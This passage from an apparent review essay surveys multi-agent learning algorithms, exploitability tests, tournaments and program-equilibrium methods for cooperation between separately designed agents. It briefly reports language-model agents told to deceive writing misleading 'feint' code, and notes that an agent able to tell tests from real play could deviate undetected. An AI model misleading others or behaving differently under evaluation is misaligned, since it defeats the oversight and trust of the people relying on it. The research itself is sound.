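
Cross-play between separately trained copies shows whether chance differences in training disrupt cooperation. Lee and colleagues trained DUOS five times and paired agents from different runs. These pairs learned to cooperate about as well as pairs from the same run.

POLA did worse on this test. *Best Response Shaping* (2024) compared six separately trained POLA agents in the Coin Game. Two of them exploited other POLA agents but could not cooperate with copies of themselves. The other four cooperated with copies of themselves but let other POLA agents exploit them. A designer who agreed to "use POLA" could therefore have ended up with either kind, and averaging their results would have hidden the difference.

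All five DUOS runs used the same mixture of training partners and the same objective, so the test doesn't cover designers who make different choices. Stastny and colleagues found that cooperation suffered most when the agents had different welfare functions.

### Naive and fixed partners

Testing DUOS only in self-play would not have revealed that it exploits a naive learner. When DUOS played a naive learner, both agents at first cooperated in about half of the rounds. By the end of the lifetime, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. Over the lifetime, DUOS averaged a payoff of 3.96 per round and the naive learner averaged 0.90, less than the 1 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting.

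Lee and colleagues tested whether DUOS achieved this with a single extortionate policy or by changing its policy as the learner changed. They took DUOS's final policy from each lifetime, held it fixed, and let the same naive learner play against it from the start. The learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds in the last match, so DUOS's changing policy had produced the cooperation. The naive learner also took larger learning steps than any DUOS had encountered in training, so DUOS had learned more than how to exploit one speed of learning.

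Testing an agent against fixed partners can reveal simpler weaknesses. An agent that cooperates unconditionally does badly against a partner that always defects, and an exploitative agent takes advantage of a partner that always cooperates. *LOQA* (2024) introduced a shaping method based on estimates of how the partner values its actions. In the Coin Game, LOQA agents averaged 0.3 with copies of themselves, compared with 0.35 for two unconditional cooperators. They averaged −0.05 against a partner that always defected, so they had not simply learned to leave the other player's coins alone.

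### Opponents trained to exploit the algorithm

The partners so far were not designed to find weaknesses. To measure *exploitability*, a researcher freezes the learning algorithm, trains a new opponent to earn as much as possible against it, and compares the opponent's payoff with that of a sensible reference strategy:

$$\text{exploitability}=V(\text{trained exploiter})-V(\text{reference strategy}).$$

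Both values are payoffs against the algorithm under test. Lee and colleagues used tit-for-tat as the reference in the prisoner's dilemma. In matching pennies, a game of pure conflict where the winner gets 1 and the loser −1, they used a random choice of heads or tails. The exploiter could see DUOS's current policy before each match.

The second stage of DUOS's training used such exploiters. In each of six rounds, Lee and colleagues trained a new exploiter against the latest version of DUOS and then trained DUOS further. Exploiters made up 30% of the new mixture. The rest consisted of copies, naive learners and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. The results were:

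| Game | Before exploiter training | After | Runs that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0.376 | 0.144 | 10 of 10 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.106 | 0.078 | 3 of 5 |

DUOS clearly improved in matching pennies, where it went from winning three of its six pairings to winning all six. The change in the prisoner's dilemma could be due to chance. One possible reason for the difference is how Lee and colleagues chose which exploiters to train against. They favoured exploiters that kept DUOS's payoff low. In matching pennies, these are also the exploiters that gain most, but in the prisoner's dilemma an opponent can hurt DUOS by defecting without gaining much itself.

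These figures are lower limits, since a better exploiter might gain more. *Best Response Shaping* used a different opponent, which searches possible continuations of the game for its best reply. This opponent never cooperated all the time with any of the six POLA agents, but always did with agents trained by the paper's own method. This is a useful criterion for a designer, because if cooperating is the best reply to an algorithm, even a selfish opponent has a reason to cooperate with it.

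Low exploitability is not always desirable, because it can come with low earnings. In Chicken, each driver gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. Lee and colleagues compared two versions of DUOS in this game, one trained only on the prisoner's dilemma and one trained on Chicken. The version trained on the prisoner's dilemma had an exploitability of only 0.020, but it kept going straight and mostly crashed into M-FOS, earning 0.11 per round. The version trained on Chicken swerved and earned 0.98, but its exploitability was 0.885.

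### Short and long deployments

An algorithm that takes time to establish cooperation may be a poor choice for a short deployment. Before its exploiter training, DUOS had the third-highest score in the prisoner's dilemma tournament after 10 matches and the highest after 50. The final version ranked first both times, but its average still rose from 1.95 after 10 matches to 2.18 after 50.

In the Coin Game, Lee and colleagues compared M-FOS agents that had trained largely with each other with a variant of DUOS that had trained only in self-play. The DUOS pair earned almost nothing in the first few episodes but overtook the M-FOS pair after the tenth. Over all 16 episodes, the two pairs earned about the same, at 0.075 and 0.073 per step. A test that stopped after five episodes would have favoured M-FOS, and one longer than 16 would probably have favoured DUOS.

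A short test can also miss an effect entirely. Reciprocator is an algorithm that rewards itself for returning its partner's good or bad treatment. Its inventors report that it influences its partner only after about 25 Coin Game episodes, and it came last in Lee and colleagues' 16-episode tournament.

### The payoff table for designers

Once every algorithm has played every other, the average payoffs form a learning game. Lee and colleagues held one tournament for each of five games. In the four two-move games, each pair of algorithms played at least 128 lifetimes of 50 matches. The following table shows part of the prisoner's dilemma results, with each entry giving the row algorithm's average payoff per round. This version of LOLA infers its partner's policy from the partner's actions. Lee and colleagues report the other algorithms' self-play results only on a scale relative to the best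 and worst, so the entries marked ≈ are converted from that scale.

| | vs DUOS | vs LOLA | vs SHAPER | vs M-FOS | vs naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DUOS** | 2.93 | 2.58 | 1.93 | 1.73 | 3.96 |
| **LOLA** | 2.76 | ≈1.8 | 1.77 | 1.53 | 2.90 |
| **SHAPER** | 2.13 | 1.92 | ≈1.6 | 1.35 | 3.53 |
| **M-FOS** | 2.00 | 1.66 | 1.42 | ≈1.0 | 3.88 |
| **Naive** | 0.90 | 2.60 | 1.57 | 1.08 | ≈1.1 |

If designer 2 deploys DUOS, designer 1 gets 2.93 by also deploying DUOS and at most 2.76 with any other entrant. So if both designers choose DUOS, neither has a reason to switch to another entrant. Among the nine entrants, this is the only equilibrium in which neither designer randomises, and it gives both almost the full benefit of cooperation. Allowing purpose-built exploiters changes this only slightly, as far as the exploitability test can detect.

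However, a payoff table can show only whether designers would gain by switching to the algorithms it includes. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026), designers choose a pretrained pricing policy and how fast it keeps learning. Two types of policy were each part of an equilibrium at a learning rate of 0.5. After the researchers added intermediate learning rates, one type was no longer part of any equilibrium, although a designer still lost little by choosing it.

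*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* comes closer to testing every pairing within one family of algorithms. It gives each designer 1,000 combinations of settings for a standard pricing algorithm and simulates all one million pairs. The only equilibrium produces prices just above the competitive level. Some other pairs earn both firms more, but in each of them at least one firm could do better by changing its settings. Good joint performance in a test is therefore no evidence that separate designers would choose the algorithms that produced it.

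### Why winning pairings and earning the most are different

DUOS ranked first in the prisoner's dilemma tournament, which excluded self-play from the scores, even though it lost six of its eight pairings. Against LOLA, for example, it got 2.58 and LOLA got 2.76. M-FOS beat SHAPER by 1.42 to 1.35, but earned far less than DUOS did in its narrow loss to LOLA. The score counts an agent's own reward, and in a game where both players can gain, an agent may earn more by letting its partner do slightly better. DUOS also gained a lot from the naive learner, but without that pairing it would still lead with 1.93, ahead of LOLA's 1.83.

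The stag hunt produced the opposite result. DUOS won every pairing but came fifth of seven. A player can outscore its partner in this game only by hunting hare while the partner hunts stag, which gives them 3 and 0 points respectively. If both hunt stag, neither wins, but each gets 4 points.

Ranks can mislead in the same way. When Lee and colleagues replaced the version of DUOS trained on the prisoner's dilemma with the one trained on Chicken in that tournament, DUOS's score rose from 1.81 to 2.11, but its rank fell from first to third of six. Because the Chicken-trained version gave way, M-FOS's score rose from 1.60 to 2.31. A designer who cares only about its own payoff should prefer the Chicken-trained version, but one who competes with the other designers for customers or investment might not.

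### How much depends on the other entrants

The original DUOS ranked first in Chicken in a field without SHAPER. When Lee and colleagues added SHAPER, DUOS fell to third with a score of 1.52. SHAPER and M-FOS had learned to go straight and DUOS did not yield to them, so its matches against them mostly ended in crashes. The naive learner finished just ahead of DUOS, at 1.53, because it had learned to swerve.

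In the Coin Game, DUOS came third of five with 0.048 per step, behind SHAPER at 0.334 and M-FOS at 0.194. The game has too many states for the network to make a separate adjustment for each, so Lee and colleagues built a variant that could only scale an ordinary policy-gradient step up or down, depending on which coins the players had last taken. After training, the scaling factors were all between 0.99 and 1.00, so this version of DUOS was in effect a naive learner. The evidence that DUOS shapes its partners comes from small games with two moves.

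Scores in each of the five games were rescaled so that the best entrant got 1 and the worst 0. Across the games, DUOS averaged 0.82, SHAPER 0.71, M-FOS 0.61 and the naive learner 0.39. DUOS did not see its partner's policy, although M-FOS did in the two-move games. But only these four entered all five games, and the averages would change with a different set of opponents.

The best-known tournaments for the iterated prisoner's dilemma have the same limitation. The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs, and tit-for-tat won both of his tournaments without outscoring any opponent head-to-head. Knight, Campbell and colleagues reran the second tournament 25,000 times with its 63 surviving programs (*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, 2025). Tit-for-tat won 63% of the reruns, and a more elaborate program that originally came third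 won 31%.

Tit-for-tat had favorable opponents because its success in the first tournament was well known, and many entrants had submitted programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. When Knight and colleagues combined the original programs with 209 newer ones, tit-for-tat dropped out of the top 16. Most of the leaders were automatically trained strategies that cooperated with each other but exploited weaker programs. Tit-for-tat also lost its lead when each move had a 1% chance of flipping by accident.

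### Published methods that failed to reproduce

A comparison is only as good as its versions of the competing methods. Lee and colleagues set pass marks for almost all their checks before running them, then tried to reproduce published results for each method. Two methods failed and did not enter the tournaments:

- **LOQA** reached the published prisoner's dilemma policy in one of three runs with the settings in its paper and in none of three with those in its released code.
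- **Advantage Alignment** failed in all six runs. Its inventors had not released code for their prisoner's dilemma experiment or stated the payoffs, so Lee and colleagues rebuilt the method and tried two sets.

These failures don't rule out the methods, because there were few runs and the rebuilt version of Advantage Alignment may differ from the original. The failures also concern only the prisoner's dilemma, so they don't contradict Piche and colleagues' results with language models. But a designer who relied only on the published descriptions could have ended up with an agent that did not cooperate.

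Reciprocator failed all eight runs when it used the formula in its paper but passed all eight with its released code, so two designers who both say they use Reciprocator could deploy different algorithms. SHAPER fell slightly short of its pass mark in the prisoner's dilemma.

Lee and colleagues reconstructed COALA-PG because no code was available. Their version learned to extort naive learners, as reported, but it did not reproduce the cooperation that Meulemans and colleagues found after training in a mixed group. The tournament therefore used a version trained only against naive learners, and its last place in the prisoner's dilemma does not show how COALA-PG agents that have learned to cooperate would perform.

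### When designers copy what pays

Designers may later drop an algorithm that earns little and copy one that earns more, which changes the partners that everyone else's agents meet. In Lee and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, DUOS would spread under such copying because, in a population of DUOS and any one of its rivals, DUOS earns more than the rival does against both DUOS partners and rival partners.

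McAvoy and colleagues study this process with a simpler algorithm, *fairness-mediated team learning* (FMTL). At each learning step, an agent tries a small random change to its memory-one policy and calculates how it would do against the partner's current policy. A selfish learner keeps the change if its own payoff $\pi_1$ would rise. An FMTL agent instead picks one of two tests at random. With probability

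$$\omega=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\pi_1-\pi_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

it keeps the change if the sum of both payoffs would rise. Otherwise, it keeps the change if the gap between the payoffs would shrink. In the main experiments, $\sigma$ was 0.1. An FMTL agent then always aims for a higher sum when the payoffs are equal, but does so only 14% of the time when they differ by 0.2 and 1% of the time when they differ by 0.3.

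In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent received 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector received 2 and the cooperator −1. Two selfish learners with random starting policies reached mutual cooperation in only about 6% of 100,000 runs. When one agent used FMTL, most runs ended in cooperation. FMTL worked even when both agents started by always defecting, a state that two selfish learners never left.

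Mutual defection gives equal payoffs, so the FMTL agent starts by trying to raise the sum of the payoffs and occasionally cooperates. If its partner exploits this, the payoffs diverge and the agent switches to closing the gap between them, which discourages unconditional cooperation. It eventually finds a policy that makes cooperation the partner's best reply, and the selfish partner learns to cooperate. The agent needs both goals, because selfish partners exploited agents that considered only the sum, and agents that considered only the gap settled for equal but low payoffs.

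To model copying, McAvoy and colleagues use the *replicator equation*. If a share $x$ of the population uses FMTL, and $f_F$ and $f_S$ are the average payoffs of FMTL and selfish learners against the current population, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x(1-x)(f_F-f_S).$$

FMTL spreads whenever it earns more on average. The result depends on how many learning steps the agents take before their designers compare payoffs:

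| Learning steps before comparison | Outcome in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 20 | Selfish learning takes over |
| About 20 to 60 | Whichever algorithm is common enough at the start takes over |
| More than about 60 | FMTL takes over, even from a share of one in a thousand |

FMTL needs time because its early attempts at cooperation reduce its reward, so it displaces selfish learning only if designers change algorithms slowly compared with how fast the agents change their policies. In every game that McAvoy and colleagues studied, a selfish learner earned at least as much as its FMTL partner. Selfish learning still died out in most of these games because pairs of selfish learners did badly.

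Selfish learning survived in games where it was already efficient. In a version of the battle of the sexes, for instance, two selfish learners reached the highest possible average payoff but often split the total unequally. FMTL split it fairly, but this fairness gave FMTL no advantage because copying depends only on average payoffs.

FMTL also needs information that a designer may not have, namely both agents' payoffs on a common scale and whether a change of policy would raise the sum of those payoffs or reduce the gap between them. A designer could therefore try to manipulate it with false reports, as with any welfare function. McAvoy and colleagues chose $\sigma$ separately for each game, although a single value of 0.25 gave similar results.

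### When selection favours more selfish skill

Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, reach a less hopeful result for the prisoner's dilemma, although Christian Hilbe is an author of both studies. Their learners differ in *payoff sensitivity*, written $\beta$. From time to time, a player compares its current payoff $\pi$ with the payoff $\pi'$ it would get from its other action, and switches with probability

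$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\pi'-\pi)}}.$$

At $\beta=0$ the player tosses a coin. At a high $\beta$ it nearly always chooses whatever pays more at that moment.

With McAvoy and colleagues' payoffs, defecting always pays 1 more than cooperating, so a player cooperates in a share $1/(1+e^{\beta})$ of rounds. That is 12% for $\beta=2$ and 0.7% for $\beta=5$. The average payoffs are:

| | Player 2: $\beta=2$ | Player 2: $\beta=5$ |
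|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: $\beta=2$** | 0.12, 0.12 | −0.11, 0.23 |
| **Player 1: $\beta=5$** | 0.23, −0.11 | 0.01, 0.01 |

Choosing a sensitivity is itself a prisoner's dilemma, in which choosing the higher sensitivity corresponds to defecting. Couto and colleagues simulated a population in which more successful players had more offspring, with small random changes in sensitivity. In most prisoner's dilemmas, sensitivity kept rising, defection became more common and average payoffs fell.

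Sensitivity did not keep rising in every game. It settled at a finite level when exploiting a cooperator gave only a slightly higher payoff than mutual cooperation, because a player that sometimes cooperated made its partner more likely to cooperate too. It also stopped rising in many games like Chicken, because a noisy learner occasionally abandons the equilibrium that gives it the lower payoff, and its more sensitive partner responds by yielding.

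Couto and colleagues also assume that learning algorithms change much more slowly than behaviour, so the speed of copying does not explain why the two studies disagree. Slow change in learning algorithms is therefore not enough to make cooperation spread.

The difference in what players can learn does matter. In Couto and colleagues' main model, a player learns an action for a single round, so its cooperation cannot depend on what its partner does. In McAvoy and colleagues' model, players learn policies for a repeated game, and an FMTL agent can use reciprocity to make it in a selfish partner's interest to cooperate.

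The studies also vary different parts of the learning algorithm. Couto and colleagues vary only how reliably learners pursue their own payoff. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, these learners cooperate only by mistake, so selection for better learning removes cooperation. McAvoy and colleagues vary the learners' objective, so their FMTL agents cooperate on purpose.

Allowing reciprocity can reverse the effect of sensitivity even if the players stay selfish. Suppose they choose between always defecting and tit-for-tat in a repeated game with the same payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9. By Couto and colleagues' formula, both players use tit-for-tat 25% of the time at $\beta=0$, 61% at $\beta=2$ and 94% at $\beta=5$. With any discount factor above two thirds, more sensitive players cooperate more. Couto and colleagues also find that, with these two strategies, the discount factor affects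 how sensitivity evolves.

However, cooperation is easier when agents can choose between only two policies, because selfish learners then can't gradually give up reciprocity through intermediate policies. McAvoy and colleagues' selfish learners could use any memory-one policy, and they rarely cooperated. But McAvoy and colleagues let only two learning algorithms compete at a time, whereas Couto and colleagues let sensitivity change in small steps. It therefore remains open whether a slightly more selfish variant of FMTL could spread among FMTL agents, and whether further variants could then reduce cooperation step by step.

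## Making one's training design conditional on the other's

Suppose both designers have found a way of training cooperative agents that passes these tests. Each can promise to use it, but a bare promise changes little. In Piche and colleagues' bargaining game, a designer could train a language model on the sum of both rewards or on the agent's own reward, with these average rewards per round:

| | Designer 2: sum | Designer 2: own reward |
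|---|---|---|
| **Designer 1: sum** | 49.9, 49.9 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| **Designer 1: own reward** | 50.6, 17.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Designer 1 gets 0.7 more by breaking its promise to train on the sum if designer 2 keeps the same promise, and 10 more if designer 2 breaks it. A designer therefore has no reason to reciprocate the other's promise, even if everyone believes that promise.

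Each designer can promise to train on the sum of both agents' rewards if the other designer does, and otherwise on their own agent's reward. If both keep this promise, each gets 49.9. A designer who trains selfishly instead gets 27.5, because the other then trains selfishly too. The condition also protects each designer from getting 17.5, the result of training on the sum when the other doesn't. Because the condition applies to training, the agents don't need to reciprocate during play. Advantage Alignment agents, which do, got only 41.6 each in this game.

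Each designer's condition has to refer to the other's actual design, since otherwise each still relies on the other's word. The conditions can also be circular. If each design cooperates only if the other does, both cooperating and both defecting satisfy the rules. Game theorists have studied this circularity in programs that read each other's code.

### The program that cooperates with its copy

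In a *program game*, each player submits a computer program that takes the other program's source code as input and then chooses an action. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs where neither player can gain by changing only their own.

Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004. He proposed that both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise (Oesterheld, 2018, *Robust program equilibrium*). Suppose a single round of the prisoner's dilemma pays each player 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, and if only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Two copies of the program get 1 each. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 0, so neither player gains by switching. Cooperation therefore doesn't depend on a later round in which the players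 can punish each other. The program also avoids the circularity of each program having to predict the other, because it only compares their texts.

But the equilibrium is brittle. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that two versions of this program with slightly different code defect against each other. Designers who write their code separately would have to agree on every character, including spaces, even if their programs behave identically.

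### Cooperation by proof

A more robust program bases its choice on what the other program does. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) analyses one called DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which later work calls DupocBot. It searches all proofs of up to $k$ characters and cooperates if one proves that the other program will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

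What two DupocBots do against each other is less obvious, since each must first prove something that depends on what the other can prove. Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and around 95% expected both searches to fail and both programs to defect. In fact both cooperate if $k$ is large enough. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, for proofs of limited length. The argument runs roughly as follows:

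1. The source code implies that if there is a short enough proof of mutual cooperation, both programs find it and cooperate.
2. Logicians can construct a sentence $\Psi$ that refers to itself: "If $\Psi$ has a proof, both programs cooperate."
3. Suppose $\Psi$ has a proof. Adding a check of that proof and applying $\Psi$ then gives a proof of mutual cooperation.
4. By the source code, such a proof makes both programs cooperate. So if $\Psi$ has a proof, both programs cooperate. That is exactly what $\Psi$ states, so this reasoning is a proof of $\Psi$.
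5. Since $\Psi$ has a proof, both programs cooperate.

The whole argument is itself a proof of mutual cooperation with a limited length, so both searches find it once $k$ is large enough.

The same logic works against a more trusting program, CUPOD or CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other when $k$ is large, because the self-fulfilling proof is now a proof of defection. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) showed in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that when DupocBot plays CupodBot in their proof system, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the value of $k$. A designer who plans to disclose its design should therefore cooperate only on proof of cooperation, even though cooperating by default looks friendlier.

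DupocBot needs to verify that its partner will cooperate, but the partner's code can differ from its own. Verification is difficult because searching through every possible proof takes time that grows exponentially with the proof's length. Critch and colleagues note that trying the right proof first would reduce this to a fraction of a second, so the designers could supply the proof along with the programs. Cooper and colleagues raise a harder problem, that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

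Critch and colleagues also suggest an informal counterpart for institutions. Each of two institutions first adopts an internal policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will. Each then inspects the other's policies, culture and staff, and both sign a document predicting that they will cooperate. The document can't enforce cooperation, so it works only because the inspections showed that each side would act on the prediction.

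### Cooperation by simulation

A program can also find out what the other will do by running it. If both programs do this, each simulation starts another and the process never ends. Oesterheld's *ε-grounded FairBot* avoids this by cooperating with a small probability $\varepsilon$ without running the other program. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the resulting action. When two of these programs play each other, the chain of simulations ends as soon as one of them cooperates without starting another simulation. Every earlier program in the chain copies that action, so both players cooperate.

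If the other program cooperates with probability $y$, the ε-grounded program cooperates with probability

$$x=\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)y.$$

This is the response rule from the earlier reciprocity example, with unconditional cooperation $q=\varepsilon$ and reciprocity $r=1-\varepsilon$. With the payoffs above, the other player does best by cooperating fully when $r$ exceeds 0.5, so $\varepsilon$ must be below 0.5. A small $\varepsilon$ gives a defector little to exploit, but the chain takes $1/\varepsilon$ runs on average, or 100 runs when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01.

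A program that simulates the other player's program responds the same way to any two programs that act alike, so cooperation doesn't require exact copies. A simulating program can also cooperate with one that searches for proofs, so the designers don't have to agree on a method. However, Cooper and colleagues prove that without a shared source of random numbers, simulation-based programs can't sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's approach can.

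### From programs to training designs

One way to apply these ideas to learning agents would be to let each read the other's neural network. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* why this is impractical. A network may have billions of parameters, and one that takes it as input has to be larger still, so two agents that read each other would have to keep growing. They would also have to recognise when different parameters produce the same behaviour, and no one has a workable way to do this.

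The design that produced the network is much shorter. It consists of the training code, the reward function, the data or training partners, and the settings. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that software could be much better than people at making its workings legible and at making sophisticated conditional commitments. But conditioning on a training design differs in several ways from conditioning on a finished program.

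**Training is random.** Two of Piche and colleagues' eight Advantage Alignment runs ended in greedy play, so an agent can defect even if its designer kept the promise. Critch and colleagues analyse a version of DupocBot that allows for chance. It searches for a proof that the other program cooperates with probability at least $q$, and cooperates with probability $q$ if it finds one. When two of these programs play each other, both cooperate with probability at least $2q-1$, or $q^2$ if their random choices are independent. If six in eight training runs succeed, $q$ is 0.75, and both agents cooperate in about 56% of independent pairs. The designers could raise this figure by testing their agents and retraining those that fail, but the testing would have to be part of the agreed design.

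**Simulation takes a lot of compute.** Each run in the chain would now be a complete training run. Raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.25 cuts the average from 100 runs to four. But the simulating designer then cooperates with a selfish one a quarter of the time, which gives the selfish designer 0.5 instead of almost nothing.

A learning agent's policy keeps changing after deployment, so inspecting the agent beforehand shows only its policy at that moment. If a designer makes their training design conditional on the other agent's learning algorithm, the condition also covers how that agent responds to later experience. It does not cover a later decision by the other designer to retrain or replace the agent.

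Two designers have different rewards and data, so a condition that required identical training designs would reject almost every partner. The condition has to list the features of the design that matter. Naming the algorithm is not enough, because agents trained with Meulemans and colleagues' method learned either only to extort or also to cooperate, depending on their training partners.

A disclosed design is also worth little unless the other side can confirm that the designer used it, which is a separate technical problem.

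### Transparent agents that shape each other

People wrote the programs described so far. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) tests whether agents can learn similar behaviour. Two agents repeatedly play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, updating their policies between rounds but keeping no memory of earlier ones. Each can predict how the other will act towards it, but must act without a prediction at least 0.1% of the time so that the chain of predictions ends. A policy sets how often the agent predicts, and how likely it is to cooperate when it makes no prediction, when it predicts cooperation and when it predicts defection. The ε-grounded program is one such policy.

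Naive learners always ended up defecting. Even when they started close to the ε-grounded program, cooperation began to decline after a few hundred updates. Against a partner that reciprocates almost perfectly, cooperating outright earns a slightly higher payoff than predicting the partner's move and copying it, so naive learners stop reciprocating, much as they do in the iterated game.

LOLA learners did learn to cooperate. Hutter ran each pairing 100 times in the prisoner's dilemma and in Chicken. In both games, mutual cooperation pays 30 each, and exploiting a cooperator pays 40 and leaves the other with 0. Mutual defection pays 10 each in the prisoner's dilemma, while a crash in Chicken pays −30 each. The average payoffs for pairs of identical learners were:

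| Learners | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | about 10 | about 20 |
| LOLA, look-ahead rate 1 | 28.80 | 22.50 |
| LOLA, look-ahead rate 3 | 29.79 | 21.17 |
| LOLA, look-ahead rate 30 | 23.89 | 19.66 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a look-ahead rate of 3 was close to the best choice against every rate that Hutter tried, so two designers could both choose it and stay with it. This is better for designers than program equilibrium alone, because they don't have to write the cooperative program themselves.

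In Chicken, transparency and shaping together barely helped. A LOLA agent with a look-ahead rate of 3 got 33.00 against one with a rate of 1, which got 9.80. Some agents did better than their partners by moving towards going straight regardless of the prediction, so their partners could do no better than swerve. When both agents used the approximate updates from the original LOLA and Stable Opponent Shaping papers with a high look-ahead rate, both could end up going straight, the worst outcome for both.

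Hutter also found a case where a conditional promise about the algorithm itself would help. In the tandem game, two Stable Opponent Shaping agents do better than two LOLA agents, but a LOLA agent exploits a Stable Opponent Shaping agent. Choosing between the two algorithms is therefore a prisoner's dilemma for the designers. If each could commit to Stable Opponent Shaping on condition that the other did, neither would gain by choosing LOLA.

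### A single number instead of the source code

Designers may be unwilling to disclose everything. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, show that agents can cooperate when much less is disclosed. In their model, each agent sees only one number before it acts, a noisy measure of how much the two policies differ.

In an example prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each designer chooses a threshold for its agent. Each agent sees the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent, and cooperates if this total is no higher than its own threshold. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate.

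Suppose designer 1 lowers its threshold by a small amount $s$. The gap is now $s$, so agent 1 defects with probability $2s$ and gains 1 each time. But agent 2 also sees the gap and defects with probability $s$, which costs agent 1 3 each time. The overall change is

$$2s-3s=-s,$$

so designer 1 loses by making its agent less cooperative. With the payoffs used earlier in this section, losing the other agent's cooperation costs only 2, and the two effects cancel exactly.

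Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that a single number describing how much two agents differ, if the measure is suitable, can sustain every outcome that full access to source code can. They also tested whether neural networks can learn to use such a number. In a more complex prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gave each agent −1 and mutual defection gave each −5. The agents took turns improving their own payoff against the other's current policy. With no earlier training, they averaged −5.26 over 26 runs. In another 28 runs, each agent first trained to do well against copies of itself and against random policies. The agents ended up cooperating partially in 26 of these runs, and averaged −2.77 over all 28. They had cooperated almost fully after the first stage, then unlearned some of that cooperation.

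The paper conjectures that agents could also cooperate on this basis if they can tell that similar learning procedures produced their policies. A trusted third party could then compare two training designs and report only how similar they are, which would reveal far less than sharing the designs. The comparison would have to give enough weight to important differences, such as whose reward the agent maximises, because two designs can differ in this way and still share almost all their code.

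### How much transparency is enough

Duclaux and colleagues identify when partial information is too weak to help. In their model, each program receives a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each program the other player might have submitted. A player has *undetectable deviations* if it can always switch to a program that takes any action it wants without changing the other's belief. When both players can do this, the programs' equilibrium outcomes are exactly the base game's equilibrium outcomes without randomisation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

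Disclosure helps only if the disclosed part constrains what the agent does. A designer who reveals everything except the reward function may still be able to deviate undetected. A designer who lets the other side test the finished agent may also be able to deviate undetected, if the agent can tell tests from real play.

To measure how much information cooperation requires, Duclaux and colleagues used a library of eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and two that always cooperate or always defect. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that the information removes, from 0 to 1. Each program also had a level of *caution*, the minimum probability it must assign to partners that it would cooperate with before it cooperates. When the information was about how programs behave, the results were:

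| Caution | Lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1 |

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common. Every population at or above these levels reached full cooperation, and none below them did. A designer who insists on certainty therefore needs complete disclosure, but one who accepts some risk of exploitation can cooperate with much less disclosure.

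The exact levels depend on the eight programs and on an assumption about how some proof searches turn out, which is an open mathematical question. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appeared at high transparency, but no single level separated it from defection.

### Language models that read and write strategies

Language models could make it more practical to condition one design on another, because they can read code without a formal proof. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs for the iterated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' names were hidden and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. Newer models probably do better.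 Programs that made random choices were harder to predict, which is a problem for designers who want to predict the result of a random training process.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the language model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each pair submitted programs ten times, and each agent could read the other's previous program before writing a new one. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their payoff. Others also had instructions either to avoid deception and exploitation or to deceive where it helped.

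All three kinds of agent generally earned the most when paired with cooperative agents. The deceptive agents often tried to exploit their partners, and only they made significant use of feints, meaning code written mainly to mislead its reader, but they did not substantially outperform their opponents. In a simulation where agents with higher payoffs became more common, either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, while plain payoff maximisers always took over in the Coin Game.

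These experiments are only weak evidence for program equilibrium. Each program played ten rounds, so agents could cooperate through ordinary reciprocity without using each other's code. They largely did so, since their programs examined each other's code most in the first game and much less afterwards.

Glass (2026) removes repeated play in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*. A language model reads both players' written strategies, then applies the decider's to choose whether to share a sum equally or take all of it. Each pair plays twice, swapping roles. In a tournament of nine strategies, first place went to the one that shared with exactly those strategies that would share with it. The two that ignored the other player's strategy, by always sharing or always taking, came last. Written strategies avoid the problems of arbitrary code, which had defeated entrants in a 2013 tournament where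 programs received each other's source code. According to Glass, the top three programs in that tournament ignored the code they received and played at random.

### Bullies and too many equilibria

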